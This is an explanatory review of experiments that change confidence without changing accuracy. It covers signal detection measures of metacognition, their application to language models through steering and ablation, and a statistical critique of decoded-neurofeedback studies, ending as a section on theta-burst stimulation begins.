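# Changing confidence without changing accuracy, in human brains and in AI models

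## Confidence, accuracy and how they are measured separately

In psychology and neuroscience, confidence is a person's estimate of how likely their own judgement is to be correct. It is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Confidence usually tracks accuracy, though not perfectly. Some experimenters have raised or lowered people's confidence while accuracy appeared to stay the same, using magnetic pulses, weak electric currents and, in a 2016 experiment, neurofeedback (training in which people earn rewards for producing a certain pattern of brain activity). AI researchers have begun comparable experiments on language models, whose internal activity they can alter directly.

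A dissociation is a result in which an intervention changes one measure but not another, in this case confidence but not accuracy. It suggests that the brain or the model represents confidence separately from the evidence behind its answer. How strongly it suggests this depends on exactly what changed, because "confidence" covers several different quantities.

### A choice, then a rating

In the usual experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and presses a key to say whether they drift left or right. Psychologists call this a forced choice because "don't know" is not an option. The person then rates how sure they are, perhaps from 1 to 4 or as a percentage. A session repeats this for hundreds of trials. Psychologists call how well the person judges the dots first-order performance, and they call the rating a confidence report. Some experimenters ask for a bet instead of a rating.

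Accuracy and confidence normally rise and fall together because both depend on how good the evidence is. When motion is clearer, people judge it more accurately and more confidently. Even when the experimenter holds the difficulty constant, noise in the nervous system makes some trials look clearer than others, and people tend to be more accurate and more confident on those trials.

Confidence is hard to study on its own because changes in accuracy also affect it. If a magnetic pulse blurs someone's vision, their confidence will drop, but the loss of accuracy already explains that drop. An experimenter therefore has to show that first-order performance held steady, using a measure that a habit of pressing "right" cannot distort.

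### Evidence and criteria

Signal detection theory provides that measure. In this theory, each stimulus produces a single number in the observer, called the internal evidence, x. Rightward motion tends to produce positive values and leftward motion negative ones, but noise spreads the values for each direction into a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between their peaks, in units of their common standard deviation. If d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell the directions apart at all.

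To choose, the observer compares x with a cut-off, the choice criterion c, and answers "right" whenever x is above it. Moving c makes "right" answers more or less common without changing how well the observer tells the directions apart. Both numbers come from two simple rates. Call "right" answers to rightward motion hits and "right" answers to leftward motion false alarms. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

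d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Confidence can be modelled by adding just two more cut-offs, one on either side of c. Evidence beyond these cut-offs gets a high confidence rating, and evidence between them gets a low one. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, work through a case with d′ = 2, c = 0 and confidence cut-offs at −1 and +1. The observer in this case reports high confidence for 59% of correct answers and 14% of errors.

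If the confidence criteria move in to −0.5 and +0.5, the same formulas give high ratings for 82% of correct answers and 42% of errors, and the overall share of high ratings rises from 52% to 76%. The choices stay the same because they depend only on c. So even the simplest version of the theory, with a single stream of evidence and no real monitoring system, allows confidence to change while accuracy stays the same. Such a shift in criteria is a possible explanation for the results of most of the experiments on people.

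### Three observers with 75 correct answers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each complete 100 trials and get 75 right. Ana reports 85% confidence on 42 of her correct answers and 6 of her errors, and 60% on the rest. Ben has the same impression as Ana on every trial but rates his confidence ten points higher. Cleo uses 85% and 60% as often as Ana does, but her ratings are unrelated to whether she was right. She reports 85% on 36 correct answers and 12 errors.

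| Observer | Correct answers | Mean confidence | Mean confidence when correct | Mean confidence when wrong | Type-2 ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 72% | 74% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Ben | 75 | 82% | 84% | 76% | 0.66 |
| Cleo | 75 | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0.50 |

Ben differs from Ana in mean confidence, which is the average of the ratings whether or not they track correctness. (Many papers call this metacognitive bias.) Cleo differs from Ana in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the ratings separate correct answers from errors. The last column measures sensitivity as the area under the type 2 ROC curve. "Type 2" is the traditional name for judgements about one's own answers, and "type 1" for judgements about the stimulus. An ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots hits against false alarms as a cut-off moves. Here a hit is a high rating on a correct answer, and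 a false alarm is a high rating on an error. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. Ben's extra ten points don't change the order of any two ratings, so his area equals Ana's.

An intervention that turned Ana into Ben would change mean confidence but leave sensitivity unchanged. One that turned her into Cleo would do the reverse. Together they would form a double dissociation, in which each intervention changes the measure that the other leaves unchanged. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy mix the two measures. For example, someone too modest ever to give a high rating will show almost no correlation, however good their insight.

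The ROC area also has a weakness, because it depends on how well people do the task. Someone who cannot see the dots gets half the answers right by luck and, however good their insight, cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced meta-d′ to deal with this. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone who used all the available evidence when rating would need to produce the observed ratings. It is in the same units as d′, so dividing it by d′ gives the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to first-order performance. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the choice is lost by the time of the rating.

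If Ana's errors are split evenly between the two directions, her 75% accuracy gives a d′ of about 1.35. An ideal rater with that d′ who gave high ratings to 24% of errors would give them to 56% of correct answers. Ana's ratings match those figures, so her efficiency is about 1. Ben's is also about 1, and Cleo's is zero.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that all of them were affected by factors other than metacognitive ability. Meta-d′ and the ROC area rose steeply as the task got easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of that dependence but slightly overcorrected. The ratio also rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average when Rahnev recoded the same ratings towards the top of the scale. An intervention that raises mean confidence could therefore seem to improve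 metacognitive efficiency slightly without doing so.

The measures are also less reliable with fewer trials. Scores from odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average when Rahnev used 50 trials, and at 0.86 with 100. When Rahnev deliberately corrupted 2% of the ratings, the measures fell by about one standard deviation of their normal fluctuation with 400 trials, but by only a third of a standard deviation with 50. A short session that finds "no change in efficiency" is therefore weak evidence that efficiency stayed the same.

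### Where confidence comes from

Two competing accounts describe how a person arrives at a confidence rating. In the first-order account, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence, and confidence is higher the further the evidence lies beyond the criterion for that choice. Confidence in a two-way choice can therefore never fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have produced that answer. But people often press a key and know at once that it was the wrong one, which is hard to explain on this account.

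On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the choice. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) proposes a model in which this process has its own noisy sample of evidence, correlated with the sample behind the choice but not identical to it. The process also has access to which key the person pressed. It uses both to infer how likely the choice was to be right, much as a person might judge a colleague's answer after glancing at the same dots. When the two samples disagree strongly enough, the person notices an error. If the samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one.

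In an intermediate model, the same evidence keeps accumulating after the key press. This can explain how people notice their errors, so error detection rules out the simplest first-order model without establishing a second-order one. Fleming and Daw predict, more specifically, that people's own actions influence their confidence. Ratings given after a choice should therefore distinguish correct choices from errors better than ratings given before it, and an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues found that pattern.

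In Fleming and Daw's model, a brain intervention that adds noise to the confidence sample would lower metacognitive sensitivity without changing accuracy, while one that gives people a mistaken belief about how noisy their evidence is would shift their mean confidence. But moving the confidence criteria on a single stream of evidence would also shift mean confidence, as in the case above, so such a shift cannot distinguish this model from a single-stream account. A fall in metacognitive efficiency seems to be stronger evidence. However, Fleming and Lau note that meta-d′ cannot distinguish added noise in the evidence for confidence from confidence criteria that vary from trial to trial. Because varying criteria are compatible with a single stream, a fall in efficiency would not rule out that account either.

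The separation of confidence from accuracy also matters to supporters of higher-order theories of consciousness. On these theories, a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as having it, so the information that guides behaviour could be intact while the experience is missing. The standard example is blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but discriminate targets there well above chance. *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* reports that their confidence in these answers is low and poorly predicts which are right. An intervention that lowered confidence but spared discrimination would temporarily put healthy people in a faintly similar state. Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order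 Approach to Consciousness*, do not equate confidence with consciousness, but regard confidence tasks as a convenient way to probe mechanisms the two may share. The interpretation of blindsight is disputed, and *The nature of blindsight* sets out a rival view in which the patients have degraded but conscious vision. Good discrimination with low insight also does not reveal which stage of processing is damaged. In a simulation in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, shrinking the activity in a neural network's first layer to a hundredth of its normal size left d′ high but brought meta-d′ to about zero, although the damage was to the input and not to any monitoring stage.

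### Carrying the measures over to language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Experimenters can measure confidence in an answer by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, or by prompting the model for an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

Token probabilities and stated confidence are both imperfect measures of a model's confidence. Token probabilities partly reflect fluency, so a correct answer in unusual wording can get a low probability. Stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of ratings on a 0-to-100 scale were one of three round numbers. The dispute about first-order and second-order confidence also applies to models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal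 Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) calls stated confidence first-order if it only reports the model's token probabilities, and second-order if it draws on a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

The same measures can be applied to AI models when the task is a choice between two options. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each. One task was to decide whether a sentence was missing a "the". Efficiency was always between 0.5 and 1. On the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other two models, but the differences in efficiency were too small to clearly matter in practice.

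Meta-d′ assumes a choice between two classes of stimulus, so it doesn't directly apply to open-ended questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", which make up most of what people ask language models. Some researchers work around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and the confidence levels as the responses. But they then calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence, so the ratio stays near 1 no matter how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Any remaining departures from 1 reflect the shapes of the two confidence distributions, not efficiency.

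Cacioli makes this argument against his own earlier practice. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), he used the ratio on trivia questions to compare one model in two number formats, one more compressed than the other. On identical questions, the ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in one format, the lowest of four subjects, and 1.54 in the other, the highest. The ranking of subjects by type-2 ROC area was the same in both formats.

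The ROC area needs no two-way choice, so it survives the move to open questions. Cacioli pairs it with a measure from information theory:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of the uncertainty removed. On one set of trivia questions, this fraction ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four but had the least informative confidence.

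Accuracy is also harder to measure in AI models than in tasks with dots. Cacioli's original automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence. Correcting this overturned the ranking of the models. With a scorer like that, an intervention that made a model wordier could appear to reduce its knowledge.

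### Reaching inside a model

Language models have an advantage over brains as experimental subjects because experimenters can read and rewrite the models' internal activity exactly. Most language models are transformers, which hold a vector, or long list of numbers, at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

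Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs, to push it towards or away from some state. To steer confidence, Kumaran and colleagues extracted directions in the activity that separate high confidence from low. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with zeros or an average, and checks what stops working. Kumaran and colleagues replaced it with the average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes information specific to the current answer.

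Steering tests whether a push along some direction is enough to change the confidence report. Ablation removes a part of the model to test whether the report depended on it. With either method, researchers can know exactly where they made a change without knowing what it does. For example, a vector that raises stated confidence may also carry information about the answer, or may simply make the model more likely to give large numbers.

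## Neurofeedback that raised and lowered confidence

In ordinary neurofeedback, people watch a display of their own brain activity, such as a bar that rises when one region becomes more active, and try to change it. Decoded neurofeedback, or DecNef, rewards a pattern of activity instead of an overall level. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) first learns which pattern accompanies a mental state. The person then lies in a functional MRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, and earns money when the pattern appears. The experimenters don't tell the person what the pattern represents. Earlier DecNef experiments had improved people's visual discrimination and changed how much they liked certain faces. Researchers have since given language models similar feedback.

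Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, used neurofeedback to try to raise or lower confidence at will. An earlier experiment with magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex had made people's confidence ratings less predictive of their accuracy, but noise at the last step before the rating could explain that result. Cortese and colleagues argued that if the same neural activity produced both the choice and the confidence, changing confidence should also change accuracy, whereas a later, separate process could change on its own. That argument is too simple, because an observer with a single stream of evidence can shift their confidence criteria without changing their choices. The experiment therefore has to rule out a shift in criteria as well as a change in accuracy.

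### Finding a pattern for confidence

On each trial, people watched a cloud of dots for two seconds while some drifted left or right and the rest moved at random. After a four-second delay they reported the direction, then rated their confidence from 1 ("guess") to 4 ("totally sure"). The screen showed which button stood for which answer only after the delay, and the arrangement changed from trial to trial, so people could not prepare a finger movement in advance that the classifier might pick up instead of confidence.

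The experimenters set the share of dots that drifted together so that each person would be right about 75% of the time, and adjusted it between runs if accuracy strayed by more than ten percentage points. Trials at this difficulty made up 62.5% of the total. Another 12.5% had obvious motion, and the remaining 25% had none. Eighteen people did the task in the scanner, and the 17 with usable data averaged 76.6% correct.

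The classifier worked on voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain. For each trial it took the average activity of every voxel over the six seconds from the start of the motion, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results:

f = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

p(high confidence) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the voxel activities, and the θs are the weights. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which picks out the informative voxels. The researchers fitted one classifier in each of four areas: the inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the head, and three parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Each classifier kept about 60 to 90 voxels. Some had positive weights and some negative, so the output did not simply track an area's overall activity. The classifiers for the training stage learned only from trials with correct answers, so they could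 not have learned to detect correctness instead of confidence.

*Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper, lists the classifiers' results person by person. For the ten people who went on to the training, the classifiers were right about held-out trials 65% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 86% depending on the person and the brain area.

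### Confidence and motion evidence in the scans

Scans taken before the training gave some evidence of a separation between confidence and accuracy. Classifiers distinguished correct trials from errors in every area examined, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex. They distinguished high confidence from low mainly in the frontal and parietal areas, with a marginal result in hMT, a visual area sensitive to motion.

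Cortese and colleagues then tested whether confidence simply reflected the strength of the motion evidence. They trained another classifier to distinguish perceived leftward from perceived rightward motion. Its output f is negative for one direction and positive for the other, so the absolute value of f should show how strong the evidence was. It is the closest brain-scan equivalent to the distance between x and the choice criterion in signal detection theory. If a single quantity underlies both accuracy and confidence, the absolute value of f should predict both.

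The size of f helped predict whether people had answered correctly, but no brain area showed a significant link between f and confidence after the researchers corrected for the number of areas tested. The results for two visual areas, hMT and the fusiform gyrus, were close to significant (P = 0.04 for each before correction). The researchers concluded that confidence depends on a process that comes after the perceptual decision.

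This conclusion relies on finding no link, although almost any theory would predict some link. The same people were clearly more confident when they were right, so a signal that predicts correct answers should predict confidence at least a little. Finding nothing may mean only that f is a poor measure of the evidence. When the researchers plotted f against the ratings directly, they found a relationship in the primary visual cortex, though only for leftward motion. Their data preparation also slightly favoured the frontal and parietal areas. To balance the numbers of high and low ratings, they drew ten random samples of trials and kept the one that worked best in those areas, although averaging over all ten gave the same overall pattern.

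### Training with a disc

Ten of the 17 people continued to the neurofeedback. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who could not return and anyone whose confidence they could not decode with at least 55% accuracy in two or more of the four areas. In the table published in 2017, none of the seven who dropped out falls short of that decoding threshold. They seem to have left for practical reasons, so the results probably aren't limited to people whose confidence is unusually easy to decode.

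On each training trial, people had six seconds to change their brain activity in any way they liked. They then rested for another six seconds while the slow blood-oxygen response caught up. A grey disc then showed how well they had done. Its size was proportional to the probability of the target state, averaged over the four classifiers. The target was high confidence in one block of training and low confidence in the other, but people were always told to make the disc as large as possible. A full-sized disc earned 18.75 yen, about 15 US cents. People did about 160 of these trials a day.

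Each block of training lasted two consecutive days, and the two blocks were at least a week apart. Five people started with the block meant to raise confidence, and five with the block meant to lower it. The researchers tested everyone on the dot task outside the scanner before the first day of each block and after the second, and kept the difficulty the same from the first test onwards.

Each training trial showed two seconds of randomly moving dots, although participants did not have to judge the motion. The researchers hoped that people would learn to associate moving dots with the rewarded pattern, so that the dots in the later test would bring the pattern back. They could not rule out the simpler possibility that the pattern lingered as spontaneous activity regardless of what was on the screen.

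Participants did not know what they were learning. When asked how they made the disc grow, they gave answers such as counting, concentrating on the disc and thinking about food. The researchers later asked nine of them which kind of training they had done first, and five chose correctly. This is weak evidence that they were unaware during the training, because the question came two months after the experiment for five people and five months after for the other four.

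### What changed

Upward training raised average confidence in nine of the ten people, and downward training lowered it in seven. Both groups started with an average confidence rating of about 2.0. In the first week, upward training raised it by about 0.4 points and downward training lowered it by about 0.16. People mostly kept their new level until the second week, when training in the opposite direction had much less effect.

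To disentangle these influences, the researchers fitted a model with four quantities. Cortese and colleagues (2017) report the following estimates.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean rating after upward training in week one | 0.37 points | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| Effect of downward training as a multiple of that rise | −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.08 |
| Share of the week-one change that remained a week later | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.13 |
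| Week-two effect as a multiple of the week-one effect | 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.54 |

A rise of 0.37 is about 40% of the standard deviation of the ratings before training, which is a substantial shift after two days.

The researchers detected no overall change in accuracy (P = 0.99) and no difference in accuracy between upward and downward training (P = 0.87). Confidence changed more on errors than on correct answers. After upward training, it rose significantly only on errors. The ratings therefore separated correct answers from errors less well, and meta-d′ fell (P = 0.017). After downward training, meta-d′ did not change. Upward training seems to have made people partly like Ben in the earlier example, who rates everything higher than Ana does, and partly like Cleo, whose ratings carry no information.

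### How firm is the change in confidence?

If each of the 20 changes had an independent 50% chance of going the intended way, 16 or more would do so only 0.6% of the time. But the changes came from ten people and were not independent. Someone whose confidence rose in the first week might drift back down in the second even without training, and that fall would count as a success for downward training.

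Another problem is that the researchers scaled up the second week's effects, because they were so small, before testing whether upward and downward training each worked. They estimated that the second week's changes were about 0.39 times the size of the first week's, so they divided each person's second-week change by 0.39, which multiplied it by about 2.6. A version based on the fitted model used a ratio of 0.19, which multiplied the changes by more than five. The tests then treated the ratio as exact, although it was estimated from the same ten people and its interval in the table includes zero. The version of the model that fitted best, by a very small margin, had no second-week effect.

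The correction hardly matters for upward training, because the effect is strong (P = 0.0009), but it determines whether the fall in confidence after downward training is significant (P = 0.047 with the correction, 0.087 without it). Both P values for downward training come from one-sided tests, which consider only a change in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would double them.

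The researchers also cite the model as evidence of a downward effect, but they had set it up so that downward training could only lower confidence or leave it unchanged. A version with no downward effect scored 3.6 points worse than the best one on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a model is a serious contender if the gap is less than 2 and implausible if it is more than 10. The gap here falls between the two, so a model without a downward effect is less likely but still possible.

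The cleanest comparison uses only the first week, when nobody had trained before, so no correction for order is necessary. Confidence ratings changed differently in the five people who trained upwards than in the five who trained downwards (one-sided P = 0.009, or 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). The fall in the downward group was not significant by itself. This is good evidence that ratings depended on the direction of training, though most of the difference came from the upward group.

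Neither paper includes a group with sham feedback, so each direction of training serves as a control for the other. Practice, boredom and the pleasure of earning money should affect both alike, and people earned similar amounts in each. However, the experimenter knew which direction each person was training in. An experimenter who expects a participant to become more confident might unwittingly encourage it through tone of voice or small differences in the instructions. This influence would reverse along with the training, so comparing the two directions cannot remove it. One author is the inventor on patents related to the neurofeedback method, which Cortese and colleagues declare as a potential conflict of interest.

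### How much could accuracy have changed?

A change in accuracy could have gone undetected, and how large a change depends on how many trials the researchers analysed. People completed 195 trials per test on average, but according to the 2017 paper, which gives the same accuracy statistics as the 2016 paper, the researchers analysed only threshold trials. That leaves about 122 trials per person per test.

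If someone's true accuracy is 75%, their score over 122 trials has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 122) ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

The change between two tests includes this error twice, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 5.5 points. Averaging over ten people divides that by √10, to about 1.8 points. For a sample of ten, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors, or about four points, in each direction.

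The observed changes in accuracy were close to zero, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of four after either kind of training. This corresponds to a d′ between about 1.1 and 1.6, compared with a starting value of 1.35. The interval accounts only for chance variation between trials, and any real differences in how much people improved or tired would widen it. For the difference between the effects of upward and downward training, the interval is about 5.6 points in each direction.

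A hidden change in accuracy of this size cannot explain most of the rise in confidence, but it could explain much of the fall. A signal-detection observer gives an average rating of 2.0, as in the experiment, if it is right 75% of the time and its three confidence criteria lie 0.65, 1.3 and 2 units from c on each side. If accuracy rose to 79% and the criteria did not move, the average rating would rise by just under 0.1, about a quarter of the measured rise of 0.37. If accuracy instead fell to 71%, the average rating would fall by about 0.07, more than half of the estimated effect of 0.13.

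The experiment therefore shows that upward training changed confidence by more than any plausible change in accuracy would explain, but it does not show that accuracy stayed the same. The researchers would have needed about 2,000 threshold trials per test from each of the ten people, or about 120 people doing the tests unchanged, to narrow the interval to one point in each direction.

### Could a shift in criteria explain it?

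Cortese and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that people had not simply become more willing to press 3 or 4. One is that confidence changed more on errors than on correct answers, whereas a general shift should affect both about equally. But under signal detection theory, a general shift can affect either kind of trial more, depending on where the confidence criteria start. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2, moving the criteria from ±1 to ±0.5 raised the share of high ratings slightly more on errors than on correct answers. Moving them from ±1.5 to ±1 would have raised it by 23 percentage points on correct answers and only 10 on errors. The evidence that confidence changed more on errors is also weak, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

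Their better reason is that meta-d′ fell. In theory, meta-d′ does not depend on where the criteria lie. Rahnev found that in practice it depends on them slightly, but that effect would have raised meta-d′ here.

The fall in meta-d′ was significant only after upward training, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that direction. Their test of whether meta-d′ changed differently after upward and downward training was not significant (P = 0.13), so the data do not establish a difference between the two directions. Even a real fall in meta-d′ would be compatible with a single-stream account, because criteria that vary from trial to trial also lower it. Someone who started giving higher and less consistent confidence ratings would produce the whole pattern without any change in a separate representation of confidence.

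### Did only the report change?

A broader objection is that the training changed the ratings people gave but not how confident they felt. They might have felt just as unsure as before and said 3 instead of 2. This is a serious possibility because the classifier learned to separate high-rating trials from low-rating ones using activity recorded before the response, when people may already have decided which number to give. A pattern that predicts the rating could reflect a feeling of certainty, an intention to choose a high number, or both, and the disc would have rewarded each equally.

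Cortese and colleagues consider the objection almost impossible to refute, because it applies to any experiment that measures confidence by asking people. They still offer three replies. First, confidence moved in both intended directions even though the buttons changed places on every trial. This rules out a habit of pressing a certain button, but not a preference for higher numbers, because the numbers kept their meaning wherever they appeared. Second, meta-d′ fell, though this evidence is open to the doubts above. Third, people could not say which training they had received, so they were probably not adjusting their ratings to please the experimenter. But reporting habits can change without anyone noticing, just as the brain patterns were supposed to. The researchers cautiously conclude that the training changed the representation of confidence and possibly, to a limited extent, the reporting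 mechanism too.

They also propose an experiment that would not depend on ratings. When people combine two sources of information, they tend to give more weight to the one that seems more reliable. Suppose someone sees dots drifting and also hears a sound moving left or right. If the noise in the two cues has standard deviations σ_dots and σ_sound, the ideal weight for the dots is

w_dots = (1/σ_dots²) / (1/σ_dots² + 1/σ_sound²)

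When the two cues are equally noisy, each gets a weight of 0.5. If upward training made the person treat the dots as 20% less noisy than they are, the weight of the dots would rise to 0.61. When the dots drifted left and the sound moved right, the person would side with the dots more often than before. Downward training should have the opposite effect.

If these choices changed, it would be hard to argue that people were only using the rating scale differently. Finding no change would be less informative, because the brain may weigh information from the senses automatically, using estimates of noise that have little to do with the confidence people report. Researchers still don't know how reported confidence relates to the brain's own estimate of the probability of being right, and *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning* (Cortese, 2021) lists this among the field's open questions.

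### What the training did to the brain

There is surprisingly little sign that people learned to produce the target pattern, although the name "neurofeedback" suggests they did. The 2017 paper reports no marked learning curve within or across days, and mixed success when the researchers averaged the four areas, as they did to set the size of the disc. The payments are consistent with this. People earned an average bonus of 1,470 yen a day in upward training and 1,550 in downward training, out of a possible 3,000. Since the bonus was proportional to the size of the disc, the average probability of the target state must have been about 49% and 52%, close to the 50% that a classifier with no information would give.

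Cortese and colleagues stress that success rates were very high in the best area on each trial. But if each of the four areas succeeded independently half the time by chance, at least one would succeed on 94% of trials. People may still have learned from the occasional trial on which the pattern happened to appear, since reward can strengthen a link between the dots and a pattern without making the pattern more frequent overall.

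Differences between people provide more persuasive evidence. People who produced the high-confidence pattern more strongly on the second day of upward training also showed larger rises in confidence (r = 0.70 across ten people). Downward training showed no such relationship (r = 0.08). The researchers also report a correlation of 0.68 for both kinds of training pooled, but this partly repeats the main result because the pooled data include the difference between the ten upward and ten downward points.

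The researchers also checked whether the training had worked through the visual areas, since people who learned to see the dots more vividly might become more confident for that reason. For each target area, they tried to predict the classifier's output on each training trial from activity in that area and in others. The target area's own voxels explained more than 70% of the variation, and the visual areas explained much less. The training signal therefore seems to have been fairly local, at least among the eight areas analyzed.

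That leaves most of the brain unexamined, and confidence may be decodable from much of it. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* reports that confidence was decodable in at least one person from 72.5% of brain regions after correction for 50 comparisons, and from 26.5% under the strictest correction. Researchers may be able to decode confidence from an area that doesn't produce it. The frontal and parietal areas also take part in attention and memory, as Cortese and colleagues acknowledge, so the training might have changed how closely people attended to the dots. They reply that nothing except confidence changed, and that in an earlier experiment greater attention made people's ratings more conservative, the opposite of what upward training did. The claim that nothing else changed depends on the accuracy result, which has a margin of four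 points.

Kvamme and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain behavior causality* that a good control group can show that neurofeedback training changed both brain activity and behaviour, but not that the first change caused the second. One of their examples is a claim from an earlier DecNef experiment. Training might alter a person's strategy or mood, which could produce both the brain pattern and the new behaviour. In a drug trial, the experimenter decides who gets the drug, but in neurofeedback the experimenter decides only which brain activity to reward, and the person produces it by unknown means. An experimenter who steers a language model's activations doesn't face this problem, because they change the activations directly.

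Practical obstacles have slowed the work needed to resolve these doubts. In *DecNefLab*, Olza, Santana and Soto (2025) name three: people differ greatly in how well they learn, researchers have only indirect measures of progress, and the experiments are slow and expensive. They offer a computer simulation in which researchers can test training procedures before scanning anyone.

### A second experiment, with colour

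The two papers by Cortese and colleagues report the same data from the same ten people, so the second is not a replication of the first. No independent laboratory has published a well-known direct replication. The closest study is a 2019 preprint from the same research institute in Japan, *Multivoxel patterns for perceptual confidence are associated with false color detection*, by Knotts, Cortese and colleagues.

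The researchers tested whether the confidence patterns were related to what people consciously see. They trained classifiers to distinguish high from low confidence using activity in the same four brain areas, this time while people judged whether a striped pattern contained red or green. They trained another classifier to distinguish red from green using activity in the visual cortex. For three days, 15 people then earned money for producing the brain patterns for high confidence and red together while looking at stripes that were grey on more than 97% of trials. After every 16 trials, they said whether they had seen any red or green.

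People sometimes reported colour in runs that contained none. In those runs, the average probability of the high-confidence pattern was between one and six percentage points higher than in runs where they correctly reported no colour (P = 0.02, in the 13 people with enough data). The colour pattern in the visual cortex showed no such difference. Knotts and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a link between confidence and conscious perception, as higher-order theories predict.

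The result is a correlation between two things that happened in the same runs, so either could have caused the other. Someone who has the impression of seeing red may become confident because of it. Most participants were also more confident about green than about red, and when the researchers included the size of this bias in the analysis, the difference between the two kinds of run was no longer significant (P = 0.13). They point out that the effect was strongest in people with the least bias, so the bias is unlikely to have produced it.

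A less prominent result matters more for whether neurofeedback can change confidence. Participants judged red against green and rated their confidence the day before training and the day after. Their average rating went from 2.13 to 2.18, not a significant change (P = 0.60). The 95% interval for the change, from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.28, excludes the earlier experiment's estimate of 0.37 but overlaps slightly with the range around that estimate (0.25 to 0.48).

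Some differences between the experiments might explain this. People in the colour experiment had to produce two patterns at once, so the disc gave them less information about either. They also took the final test a day after training instead of on the same day, but that should not have mattered much, since the earlier participants kept most of their change for a week. The striped pattern was on the screen throughout training, so people had at least as much chance to associate it with high confidence as the earlier group had with the dots.

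As in the earlier experiment, people did not get better at producing the patterns. The average probability of the high-confidence pattern was 52% and did not rise over the three days, so Knotts and colleagues draw no conclusions about what successful training would have done. But the earlier participants seem to have been no more successful on average, and their confidence did change. The colour experiment also casts doubt on how special the frontal and parietal areas are, because a confidence classifier in the visual cortex was right 65.5% of the time, about as often as those in the four target areas. During training, though, the output of the frontal and parietal classifiers was significantly related to how confident people said they were (r = 0.68 across 13 people), while the output of the visual classifier was not.

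## Theta-burst stimulation of the prefrontal cortex and its disputed replication

With transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), unlike neurofeedback, the experimenter changes a person's brain activity directly. A coil against the scalp sends magnetic pulses through the skull, and each pulse induces a brief current in the cortex underneath. Theta-burst stimulation delivers the pulses in quick groups of three, five groups a second. Forty seconds of continuous bursts over the motor cortex makes it less excitable for about 20 minutes. Experimenters can therefore finish the stimulation before the task starts, so the coil's noise doesn't distract participants during it.

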